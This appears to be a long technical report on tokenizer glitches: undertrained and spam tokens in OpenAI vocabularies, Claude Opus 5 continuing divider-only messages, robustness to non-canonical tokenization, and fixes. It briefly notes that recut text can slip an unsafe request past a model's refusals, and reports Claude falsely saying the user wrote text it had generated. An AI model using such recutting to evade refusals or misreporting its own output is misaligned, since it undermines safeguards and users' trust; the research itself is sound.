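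Readers of the post objected to drawing conclusions from norms. One called the norm a proxy that mixes many factors and recommended ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. The reader added that the weight decay argument also assumes untied embeddings. With tied embeddings, every prediction would change the vector of an unseen token, and the Adam-based explanation would fail too.

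These objections are strongest against fi-le's inferences about the training process. The English tokens with the longest vectors include " code", " logic" and " thereby", and fi-le suggested that OpenAI might have finished training with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers on programming tasks. Another suggestion was that tokens used in reasoning get unusually large updates. The norms alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The objections matter less for the next step, where the norms only determined which tokens to test.

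### Which spam strings GPT-5 recognized

If a vocabulary contains spam, the developers either removed the spam before training the model, which leaves useless entries in the vocabulary, or trained the model on it. Asking the model what the strings mean can show which happened. A token's embedding by itself gives the model no information about the token's characters, so a model that reliably translates the token must have learned about it in training.

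The first string fi-le tried on GPT-5 was "毛片免费观看", roughly "watch explicit videos for free". GPT-5 correctly identified the text as Chinese and related to watching something, and it listed some of the characters. It seemed to recognize the sexual meaning but played it down.

In a larger test, fi-le asked five models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors in gpt-oss into English and to name each token's language. Each model got four attempts per token. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly, so the strings are not hard to translate. The table counts the results in the 49 rows that fi-le published.

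| Model | Four correct answers | Two or three | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models always recognized "铁血网", the name of a Chinese nationalist and military website. In 11 rows, no model gave a correct answer.

The successes are good evidence that these strings were in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and it is usually very difficult for a commercial model. The failures are weaker evidence that strings were absent, although fi-le considered the unrecognized strings unlikely to have been in the data. In five of the 19 rows where GPT-5 never succeeded, gpt-oss-20b was right at least twice. Either the two models trained on different text, or GPT-5 saw some of these strings and did not learn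 them. Testing the same five models on ordinary Chinese phrases of similar length would have shown how often they fail on tokens that aren't suspicious.

fi-le also noticed that the recognized strings tended to have more search results on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Some projects there are spam, and others contain lists of phrases for moderators to block. The correlation between the number of GitHub results and the number of correct answers was 0.448. This is Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring it gives 0.2, so GitHub frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

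Gambling spam could plausibly have entered gpt-oss's training data through GitHub, since OpenAI describes that data as focused on science, coding and general knowledge. But as fi-le acknowledged, a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere on the web too. fi-le considers the evidence for the adult phrases strong and the evidence for GitHub weak, which seems right.

The appendix lists other o200k tokens that cause trouble in earlier OpenAI models.

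| String | Origin | Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CHKERRQ" | a name in C code | GPT-4o mini | wrote a poem about the word "terminate" |
| "CHANTABILITY" | the end of "MERCHANTABILITY" | GPT-4o | spelled it as "Chanceability" |
| "風吹けば名無し" | a default username on the Japanese forum 2channel | GPT-4o mini | wrote about baseball |
| ".minecraftforge" | modifications for Minecraft | GPT-4o mini | spelled a different string |
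| about 100 Chinese lottery phrases | probably spam | GPT-4o mini | mostly couldn't write them |

The origins resemble those of the 2023 tokens and include forum usernames, Minecraft and word fragments. The baseball answer again suggests partial learning, because the username comes from 2channel's baseball boards.

### Gambling advertisements in ChatGPT's output

In 2026, users reported that OpenAI's models were writing such spam without being asked. 爱范儿 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, traced the reports in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in its titles?"). Early in the year, developers using GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that its messages and code contained Chinese gambling advertisements in very long conversations. In February, GPT-5.2 returned a string of Chinese and Thai gambling phrases instead of calling a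 tool, although the developer had not given it web access. In August, similar strings began to appear at the end of the titles ChatGPT automatically gives conversations.

For about half a year, OpenAI's support staff closed or merged threads about the problem. On 25 July they said they knew about it and expected future model updates to fix it. The strings began appearing in the titles about three weeks later.

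The article suggests that the odd titles may be foreign tokens close in meaning to the intended title, spam tokens from the vocabulary, symbols that the system wrongly processes as control markers, or pieces of the model's reasoning. GPT-5's answer to the Abkhaz word is an example of a foreign word with a similar meaning, although there the prompt contained the unusual token.

The gambling phrases may not come from undertrained tokens. GPT-4o mini mostly couldn't write the lottery tokens even when asked, whereas these models wrote the phrases unprompted. If a model often writes such a token, the token's output embedding can't lie far inside the cloud of the others, and the token has probably had some training. The model might also be writing the phrases in smaller pieces that it learned from spam pages. A quoted string does not show which tokens produced it, so telling these possibilities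 apart would require a record of the token IDs. Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, cautions that the reports and the spam in the vocabularies do not establish a common cause or a coordinated attack.

There is only weak evidence that "полупозвонок", Russian for "hemivertebra", is a glitch token in ChatGPT. A woman wrote on X that she had asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence containing the word into Serbian and got three screens of nonsense. AndroidInsider.ru (2026), in *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android*, suggested a glitch token as a possible cause, but its writer got a normal translation from the same request and found no comment from OpenAI. The woman and the writer may have used different versions of the model.

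This evidence does not show that GPT-6, OpenAI's newer model, has glitch tokens. The developers' reports are about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, and readers cannot tell from a title or a screenshot which model wrote it. One test would be to give GPT-6 the strings from fi-le's list, which would be good candidates if GPT-6 still uses o200k.

### Identifying models by their glitch tokens

Glitch tokens can also help outsiders work out how closed models are related. The contributor who reported the answers "distribute" and "disperse" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in February 2023 had also tried the token on a base model and instruction-tuned models outside the GPT-3.5 series.

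| Model | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base model) | often "distribute" or "disperse" |
| text-davinci-002 | "disperse" |
| text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | "distribute" |
| instruction-tuned models outside the GPT-3.5 series | something quite different |

The pattern suggests that the models in the first three rows share a base model. Post-training changes how a model answers ordinary requests, but its examples are unlikely to contain " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the way the base model handles the token mostly stays the same. Post-training also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which may be why each later model settled on one of the two words.

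The same comparison could link a company's API-only models to its open ones. It requires a shared tokenizer, and it works best with several tokens because two unrelated models might make the same substitution by chance. A company can defeat it by replacing the tokenizer or filtering the string.

Some users now also use the gambling advertisements to identify GPT models. In April 2026, according to 爱范儿, a member of the Chinese developer forum LINUX DO suspected that hackers had compromised a reseller of access to GPT models, because the answers he received contained lottery advertisements. Other members congratulated him on getting the genuine GPT. This is a poor test because another company's model could have learned the same phrases from spam or from text written by GPT models.

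### "See the below —" and Claude Opus 5

In late July 2026, users found that some short messages made Claude Opus 5, a new model from Anthropic, write long texts on subjects they had not asked about. The best-known message was "see the below —", with nothing after the dash. Nicholls (2026) reports in *What Claude Saw Below* that Claude first replied to it, as expected, that nothing had arrived. On the second attempt, Claude wrote a biography of Nicholls's late father, and later attempts produced a short story, a fictional rejection letter from a journal and messages apparently written by a user.

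*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things blog, 2026) measured the effect in 649 requests through Amazon Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's own API. Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and an OpenAI model reviewed the results. The table gives the average length of the replies to some of the messages, each sent on its own.

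| Message | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `hi` | 34 |

In Markdown, a notation for formatting text, "##" begins a heading and "---" draws a horizontal line. Two dashes have no such function and did not trigger the effect; Opus 5 replied that the message looked empty. The HTML code for a horizontal line did not trigger it either. Ten identical requests containing only "---" produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens.

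Some replies began in the middle of a word, which suggested that hidden text from Anthropic's software might be leaking out. To test this, the experimenters sent three dashes followed by the line "layout: post", like the start of a settings block for a web page. Replies began with "_id:" or "_title:", which turn "post" into "post_id:" and "post_title:". Fixed hidden text could not have matched what the experimenters had just typed, so the model must have been continuing the user's message. When they cut off an ordinary sentence in the middle of a word, the model detected the cut in all 12 attempts.

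*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, similarly explains the behavior as Claude acting like a base model and filling in what looks like an unfinished prompt. When asked afterwards why it had written the text, Claude consistently claimed that the user had sent it. Adding "math proof" or "story" to the phrase produced a proof or a story.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation, could remove the effect. Without one, Claude responded to "---" with an invented document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts on Anthropic's API. With a sentence saying that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in none of 24 attempts. With "You are a helpful assistant", it still did so in 9 of 12.

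There is no evidence in these reports that an undertrained token causes the behaviour. The strings "##" and "---" are among the most common in Markdown, so they would have appeared constantly in the training data of a model trained on web pages and code. Several unrelated strings have the same effect, and all of them look like the start or middle of a document. A sentence about the conversation also makes the problem disappear, without changing the embedding of "---". One reader compared the phrase to a character that marks the boundary between training documents in ChatGPT, but such a marker would be a special token rather than an undertrained one.

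A more likely explanation is a gap in post-training. If the post-training examples rarely include a user message that is only a divider, Opus 5 has learned little about how to answer one and continues the text instead. Undertrained tokens are also poorly covered in training, but the tokens in a divider are common and only their use as a complete message is rare.

Some users also thought the odd texts were other people's conversations that Claude was leaking. Nicholls considered this extremely unlikely, because even the supposed user messages contained Claude's favourite expressions, and many outputs used details from his life that Claude had stored in its memory feature.

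One commenter on the forum post reproduced the behaviour about 70 percent of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API. The behaviour also occurred in the preceding model, Opus 4.8. Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and suspected a patch, but he knew of no public comment from Anthropic.

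## What models do with the same text cut differently

Non-canonical tokenization gives a model a problem similar to that of a lone "---", because the tokens may all be common but their sequence is new. In training, " cat" appears very often as one token and hardly ever as " c" followed by "at".

### How many ways there are to cut a string

A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and a tokenization either cuts or doesn't cut at each one, so the string has at most 2^(n−1) tokenizations. For example, " cat" has four characters, counting the leading space, and therefore at most eight tokenizations.

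| Number of tokens | Ways to cut " cat" |
|---|---|
| 1 | " cat" |
| 2 | " " + "cat"; " c" + "at"; " ca" + "t" |
| 3 | " " + "c" + "at"; " " + "ca" + "t"; " c" + "a" + "t" |
| 4 | " " + "c" + "a" + "t" |

A string reaches this maximum only if every possible piece of it is in the vocabulary, which is why "low" has three tokenizations in the toy vocabulary instead of four.

To get the exact number, a program can work backwards from the end of the string. Let *W(i)* be the number of ways to cut the part of the string *s* that starts at position *i*, and let *V* be the vocabulary. Then

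$$W(i) = \sum_{j>i,\; s[i:j]\in V} W(j), \qquad W(n) = 1$$

For "low", W(3) = 1 by definition. W(2) = 1 because "w" is a token, and W(1) = 1 because the only option is "o" and then "w". At position 0 the first token can be "l", "lo" or "low", so W(0) = W(1) + W(2) + W(3) = 3.

The same counts let a program pick one tokenization uniformly at random. Zheng and colleagues choose the next piece, starting at *i* and ending at *j*, with probability W(j)/W(i). If all the pieces of " cat" are tokens, the program starts with " " half the time, with " c" a quarter of the time, and with " ca" or " cat" an eighth of the time each. It cuts at each of the three gaps between characters half the time, so the average result has 2.5 tokens instead of one. A "random tokenization" in the experiments below therefore usually has many more tokens than the canonical one.

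The number of possible tokenizations of a sentence depends heavily on the tokenizer and the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) counts them for sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences. Gujarati sentences average about 10^60 tokenizations with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, but only about 13 with Qwen3's, which already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters. Many Armenian sentences have only one possible tokenization in Qwen3.

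### Scores on recut prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, with no extra training, on 20 English benchmarks. They gave each model the questions in their canonical tokenization, in a random tokenization that split the canonical tokens further, and as single characters. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks, and its scores on one of them, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

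| Model | Score kept, random | Score kept, characters | GSM8K, canonical | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Qwen does remarkably well on input that looks nothing like its training data. Tang and colleagues' repair method relies on models handling such input, because it replaces a glitch token with other tokens for the same string.

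However, the averages make the weaker results look better than they are, because 11 of the 20 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing earns points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo's score fell from 77.0 to 32.4 when the text was split into single characters. That is 42 percent of its original score, but guessing alone gives 25 points. Above chance, OLMo kept only 7.4 of its 52 points, or 14 percent. Qwen lost only 2.6 points on the same test, so adjusting for guessing hardly changes its result. A few benchmarks also reveal little about some models. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Qwen scored 46.0 even with the canonical tokenization, which is below the 50 expected from guessing.

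Models kept slightly more of their scores on the short-answer benchmarks than on the multiple-choice ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer can soon rely on its own text, which it almost always writes in canonical tokens however the prompt is tokenized. Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite in their multilingual tests, where Llama and Qwen lost the most on school mathematics. The type of answer probably matters less than the particular tasks in each group.

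Of the three models, those with higher canonical scores also kept more of their score with non-canonical tokenization, and Zheng and colleagues infer that stronger models handle it better. Three models from three developers are weak evidence, but a comparison within one family supports the inference. Ghosh and Jyothi found that random tokenization lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters by 21, 20 and 16 percent on multilingual mathematics, and by 15, 12 and 11 percent on reading questions.

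### Finer cuts and BPE-dropout

Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which skips each possible merge with probability *p*, to test whether the loss depends on how finely the text is cut. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced the method in 2020 to give models varied tokenizations during training.

In the toy vocabulary, the encoder needs two merges to build "low". It makes both with probability (1 − p)², only the first with probability p(1 − p), and neither, leaving single letters, with probability p.

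| *p* | low | lo·w | l·o·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

With a small *p*, BPE-dropout leaves most words intact, whereas choosing uniformly at random would give each of the three tokenizations a third of the time. BPE-dropout can therefore produce mild changes as well as severe ones.

Zheng and colleagues used nine values of *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped the results by length ratio, the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenization. Scores generally fell as the ratio rose, and the trend was statistically significant for scores averaged over tasks (p = 0.003 in a rank correlation test).

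Cutting text more finely moves the token boundaries and also makes the prompt longer. Ghosh and Jyothi tried to separate these effects by keeping only recut prompts of nearly the same length as the originals. Among prompts at most 5 percent longer, scores on a multilingual version of ARC fell by 2.8 points on average across 24 languages. The canonical scores match those of Qwen3-8B, which lost 6.5 points with unrestricted random cuts. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the gap largely persists, but it shrank by more than half. Prompt length may not explain this reduction, because a recut prompt with almost as few tokens as the original also keeps many of the original tokens.

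### Tasks where another cut helps

Splitting the same text into different tokens can also improve a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks that depend on the letters or digits of the input and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. They gave the model single-character tokens in the first three tasks and regrouped the digits in the fourth.

| Task | Canonical | Recut | Gain in points |
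|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 | 7.0 |
| Find words whose first letters form an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 | 7.7 |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 | 33.7 |

Digit grouping plausibly explains the arithmetic result. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". The last group would hold two digits if the number were one digit longer, so each group's place value depends on the number's length. With groups counted from the right, as in "1", "000", "000", the last token always holds the units and the one before it the thousands. The model can then add matching groups and carry between them.

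The reason single characters help with code is less clear. Zheng and colleagues suggest that they give the model more direct access to spelling, but describing what a program does should depend little on spelling. Single characters also don't seem to help with spelling tasks in general. Llama scored 15.3 points lower with them on CUTE, one of the main benchmarks, which tests how well models manipulate the letters, words and sentences of a text. Spelling alone therefore does not explain which tasks benefit, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how to choose the best cut for a task automatically.

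### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models handle recut prompts much worse than post-trained models do. Zheng and colleagues compared models at different stages of post-training in two families from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, which starts from a Llama 3 base model. They gave each model general instructions split into single-character tokens and measured what share of the words it wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English. The best base model scored 0.317. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, a base model began "I aam glade tio hear", which is badly spelled but responds to the request. Most of the improvement over base models came with supervised fine-tuning.

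They suggest this happens because both kinds of model recognize the recut words but treat them as misspelled. A base model is trained to continue text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes.

To find out which part of fine-tuning matters, they trained the base model Llama-3.2-1B on instructions and answers, changing one feature of the training at a time, and tested each version on prompts split into single characters.

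| Version of the training | Result on recut prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard | spelling score 0.786 |
| Errors on the instruction also count, as in base training | still copes |
| The labels "Question:" and "Answer:" replace the chat markers | still copes |
| Instruction and answer run together without markers | spelling score 0.070 |
| Chat markers placed around the two halves of one answer | spelling score 0.181 |

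The second row rules out the explanation that the model copes because fine-tuning no longer trains it to predict the user's words. The last two rows show that neither real instructions nor markers are enough alone. The model has to learn from pairs in which a marker separates one person's text from another's reply, because these pairs don't train it to copy the style of the text into the reply. The experiment covers one small model and one training set, but the differences in score are large.

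Two further tests measured directly whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models recognize common English words split into single characters, using 500 words. In the first, the model had to repeat a word while correcting any typos. The base model succeeded on 90.8 percent of the words and the instruction-tuned model on 92.0 percent. In the second, the model saw a correctly spelled word in single characters next to a misspelled word in its canonical tokens and had to say which one was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2 percent and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 percent, where guessing gives 50.

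The first test is good evidence that base models recognize recut words. The second is weaker, because a model that is poor at spotting misspellings would also score about 50. Running the second test with both words in canonical tokens would show how well the models normally do the task. Neither test shows that base models imitate the supposed misspellings. To check that, one could give a base model text with real typos in its canonical tokenization and see whether its output degenerates in the same way.

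*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) likewise reports that models partly learn during training to treat different cuts of a text alike, although they see only one cut in training. This fits the base model's high scores in the repetition test. Recognition seems to come before post-training, which then teaches the model to answer fluently. Not everything learned in post-training carries over to other tokenizations, however. For example, a model may answer an unsafe request in one tokenization that it refuses in another.

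### Differences between languages

Zheng and colleagues worked almost entirely in English. They tested one other language, Chinese, on Qwen-2.5-7B, and splitting the text into single characters lowered scores by 3.6 points on a knowledge test and 2.0 points on mathematics. Chinese is an easy case for this kind of splitting, since a character often stands for a whole word or a meaningful part of one.

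Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. They sampled the random tokenizations from all possible ones, using five random seeds, and retokenized the whole prompt, including the answer options. The table shows the average drop in score as a share of the score with canonical tokenization.

| Model | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
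| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The English study also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 12.3 percent with random tokenization and 20.6 percent with characters. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but the loss is about twice as large in both cases.

The effect varied widely by language. In the test that kept prompts within 5 percent of their original length, the score fell by 0.1 points in English and 0.2 in Chinese, and rose by 0.4 in French. It fell by 4.5 points in Basque, 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian.

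Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenization. Multilingual tokenizers share a limited vocabulary among many languages, and languages with little text in the tokenizer's training data get few long tokens. To test the link, they fitted a statistical model that predicts whether the language model answers a recut ARC question correctly, given whether it answered the original correctly and how fragmented the original was. In English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11, so one more token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.11), or about 0.33. In Chinese, the factor is 0.38.

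The same calculation gives only 0.87 for Basque and 0.86 for Italian, so the link is much weaker in those languages. The figures compare questions within one language, not across languages. English questions with many tokens per word probably contain more rare words and names, which could make them harder to recut safely for reasons that don't apply to an entire language. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate fragmentation from other causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

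Splitting text into characters can also hurt a model less in languages that its tokenizer already cuts into very short tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi left seven Indian and Nepalese languages, along with Armenian and Marathi, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer cuts them nearly into characters. In Gujarati, Qwen's score on ARC fell from 54.3 with the canonical tokenization to 52.8 with characters, since the two tokenizations hardly differ. Gemma, whose tokenizer has longer Gujarati tokens, scored higher with the canonical tokenization but fell further, from 60.8 to 50.3.

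Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to reduce the sensitivity by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on English ARC questions. In one version, the model saw each question 30 times in its canonical tokenization. In another, it saw each question in 30 tokenizations, ranging from canonical to single characters. The table gives the average scores over all languages.

| Fine-tuning | Canonical | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
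| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| 30 varied tokenizations | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |

The varied training, which they call an effective mitigation, raised every score more than plain repetition did, even in languages that were not in the training data. But it did not make the model less sensitive to how the text was cut. The gap between canonical and random tokenization was 6.5 points before training and 7.0 points afterwards.

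### Tokens that hold part of a character

The canonical tokenization was usually the safe one in the cases so far, but for some strings it is the one that fails. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied tokens that contain only part of a character. These tokens arise because a byte-level tokenizer merges bytes without regard to where characters begin and end. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them, about 1 percent of its vocabulary.

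The string "ट能" is a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character, encoded as the bytes E0 A4 9F and E8 83 BD. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits it after the second byte, so one token holds E0 A4 and the other holds 9F E8 83 BD. The bytes E0 A4 can begin any of 64 characters, so the first token has no definite meaning until the second arrives. The second token starts with the last byte of the Devanagari letter, so the model has to use the first token to work out which letter it is.

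When such a pair is common, the model can learn it as a unit, so Jang and colleagues looked for pairs that the model had almost certainly never seen. They combined tokens so that the leftover bytes formed a valid character and the resulting string mixed two scripts. They kept only strings that the tokenizer splits into exactly those two tokens, so anyone can produce the pair by typing the string into a chat.

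To rule out undertrained tokens as a cause, they ranked the vocabulary using Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and discarded the less trained half. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with similar ranks. A pair counted as a failure only if the model couldn't reproduce the string in any of four prompts. They then repeated the test with the same strings cut at character boundaries.

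| Model | Incomplete tokens, canonical cut | Complete tokens | Same strings as the first column, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 100 pairs, except for Mistral-Nemo, which had 71. In four of the five models, the strings were easier to repeat when the tokenizer's own sequence was replaced with one it would never produce, even though the new sequence was longer. This is strong evidence that the tokens cause the trouble, not the odd combination of scripts.

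Command-R is the exception. Of its 100 pairs, 81 combined Hebrew with Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested 38 Hebrew and Korean pairs in Llama 3.1. Failures there fell from 32 to 20 when the text was cut differently, so the languages alone do not explain the exception. They suggest that Command-R's vocabulary, about twice as large as the other models', may have affected how well it learned its tokens, but they did not test this.

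These failures look like those of glitch tokens but have a different cause. Each token appears in the upper half of the ranking and presumably works well next to its usual neighbours. Earlier methods for finding undertrained tokens examine one token at a time, so they would miss such pairs. Llama 3.1 has about 71,000 possible pairs of incomplete tokens, and Command-R has about 1.5 million.

### Where other cuts arise by accident

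Most of these experiments depended on direct control of the tokens, but non-canonical sequences also occur unintentionally, for example when the tokenizer changes. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that when developers remove entries from a trained model's vocabulary, the model receives some familiar words split into new pieces.

Another source is a prompt that stops in the middle of a token. If a user's text ends in "lo" and the natural continuation is "w", a model trained on the toy corpus will give "w" too low a probability, because it has only seen "low" as a single token. Zheng and colleagues note that this partial token problem persists in the most advanced models, and that DeepSeek's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens during training to make DeepSeek-V3 more robust.

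The third source is the model's own output. A model chooses one token at a time, and nothing prevents it from writing "T" and then "he" where the encoder would produce "The". If a program stores only the text and encodes it again, the tokens change. This can happen in every turn of a conversation if software passes messages back to the model as text. *T1*, a 2026 paper on training models to use a computer terminal, calls the mismatch token drift. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes how a model's earlier reply can have different tokens when it returns as part of the next prompt.

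A token can also contain only part of a character. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a tokenizer with a vocabulary smaller than the full set of Unicode characters must either lack some characters or allow invalid byte sequences. It also proves that decoding tokens one by one can give a different string from decoding them together, so a program that decodes them one by one may change the text as well as the tokens.

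The mismatch matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more probable. If the trainer encodes the text again, it may adjust the probability of "The" although the model wrote "T" and "he". *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured how often this happens by having four models write 2,048 answers in each of three settings and comparing the original tokens with the re-encoded ones.

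The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote non-canonical tokens in 4.1 to 5.2 percent of its answers to school mathematics problems. In every other setting, the share was below 0.4 percent. Encoding the text again changed at most 0.08 percent of tokens in any setting. Of the 274 places that differed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 (for instance, from "H" + "AVING" to "HAV" + "ING") and split tokens in 8.

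Dong and Qin then tested how strongly a different cut affects training. From the same starting point, they computed one training update on a batch of answers as the model wrote them and another on the same answers with some tokens split in two. They divided the distance between these two updates by the distance between updates on two different batches. The ratio is 0 if the cut makes no difference and 1 if it matters as much as switching to a different batch.

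Splitting one random token per answer, about 1 in 25, gave a ratio of 0.56 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition. Splitting a third of the tokens raised it to 0.95. Splitting a token early in the answer moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting one late. So a small change in tokenization can shift an update considerably, even though the text and the score stay the same.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the only possible texts are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and the model has just written "ab". If each text is a single token, raising the logit of "ab" goes with lowering each of the others in proportion to its probability π. The ratio between the two unwritten texts "ba" and "bb" then changes by

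$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)} = \lambda\,\bigl(\pi(bb) - \pi(ba)\bigr)$$

where λ is the size of the step. With probabilities of 0.3 for "ba" and 0.1 for "bb" and a step of 1, the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.5. If every letter is a separate token, the update changes the prediction for the first letter and the prediction after "a". It never touches the prediction after "b", so the ratio stays at 3. Dong and Qin prove that no choice of step sizes except zero can make the two updates agree when "ba" and "bb" differ in probability. Their proof assumes a separate table of logits for each tokenization, whereas a real model uses the same weights for both.

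Whether the shift harms the finished model is uncertain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on the same fixed answers to school mathematics problems, with a tenth of the tokens split for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens did better in 14 pairs. Its average lead over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned analysis excluded two pairs in which the model with the original tokens had done badly, and gave a clearer gap of 2.9 points. They put less weight on that figure because the exclusion rule favours the original tokens. In a control, changing only the order of the training batches produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

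Real systems change far fewer than a tenth of the tokens, so the damage from this source is probably small in tasks like these. Developers can avoid it by storing the token numbers along with the text, as *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026) describe. This works only if the model also receives the stored numbers in later turns. If the software sends the earlier reply back as text, the model reads the canonical tokens, and training on the stored ones would give it a different prompt from the one it answered.

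## Preventing and repairing glitch tokens

Developers can most easily avoid undertrained tokens before training the model, when changing the vocabulary takes little work. Once the model has learned an embedding for each token ID, they have to keep the vocabulary and work around its faulty entries.

### Prevention

Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data. The best evidence for this is that GPT-NeoX has far fewer undertrained tokens than OLMo v1.7, but the two models also differ in other ways. Land and Bartolo did not test the advice directly by training the same model with a matching tokenizer and again with a borrowed one.

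They also recommend cleaning text the same way when training the tokenizer, training the model and running the finished service. Windows text files put an invisible character, the carriage return, before each line break. In GPT-2, the carriage return and the tab both appear untrained, although text that people paste into a model often contains them. In Mistral's models, most of the undertrained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. The tokenizer of Yi 9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because a program dropped the backslash from "\n", the code for a line break. These cases show the damage from inconsistent cleaning, but nobody has measured how many undertrained tokens consistent cleaning would prevent.

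The encode-decode check for unreachable tokens has the best practical record. Running it showed that the Gemma and Yi tokenizers were splitting special tokens for HTML tags. Google's Gemma team then released a fix, and 01.AI advised users to avoid one version of its tokenizer software. However, the check misses tokens that are reachable but rare in training, such as fragments.

Developers can find such tokens before the main training run by training a small model and ranking its tokens by their embeddings. Land and Bartolo recommend this check, and *MUTANT* used small models in a similar way to compare two tokenizers. A short run covers less text, so some tokens that look undertrained in it would get enough training in the full run. Developers with the training data can also encode it and count how often each token occurs.

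Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can influence the vocabulary, because several strange tokens in StarCoder2's vocabulary came from single files. So far this is only a proposal. Suppose all six copies of "qzk" in the toy corpus are on one page, every other word is on a page of its own, and each page can count only once towards a pair. After the merges that build "low", the pair q + z has a count of 1 and low + e has a count of 2, so the last two merges produce "lowe" and "lower" instead of "qz" and "qzk".

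The limit keeps out the meaningless string but creates a new fragment, "lowe". It would also be less effective against names such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which appear across many Reddit threads, unless developers applied it to whole websites.

BPE-dropout could give fragments such as "lo" some training, because the model would sometimes see them as separate tokens. Land and Bartolo note that direct comparisons on leading models are lacking. They also know of no systematic tests of how weight decay affects rare tokens in recent models, although not applying it to the embeddings of absent tokens might make the problem milder. Neither measure would help with a string that is missing from the model's data.

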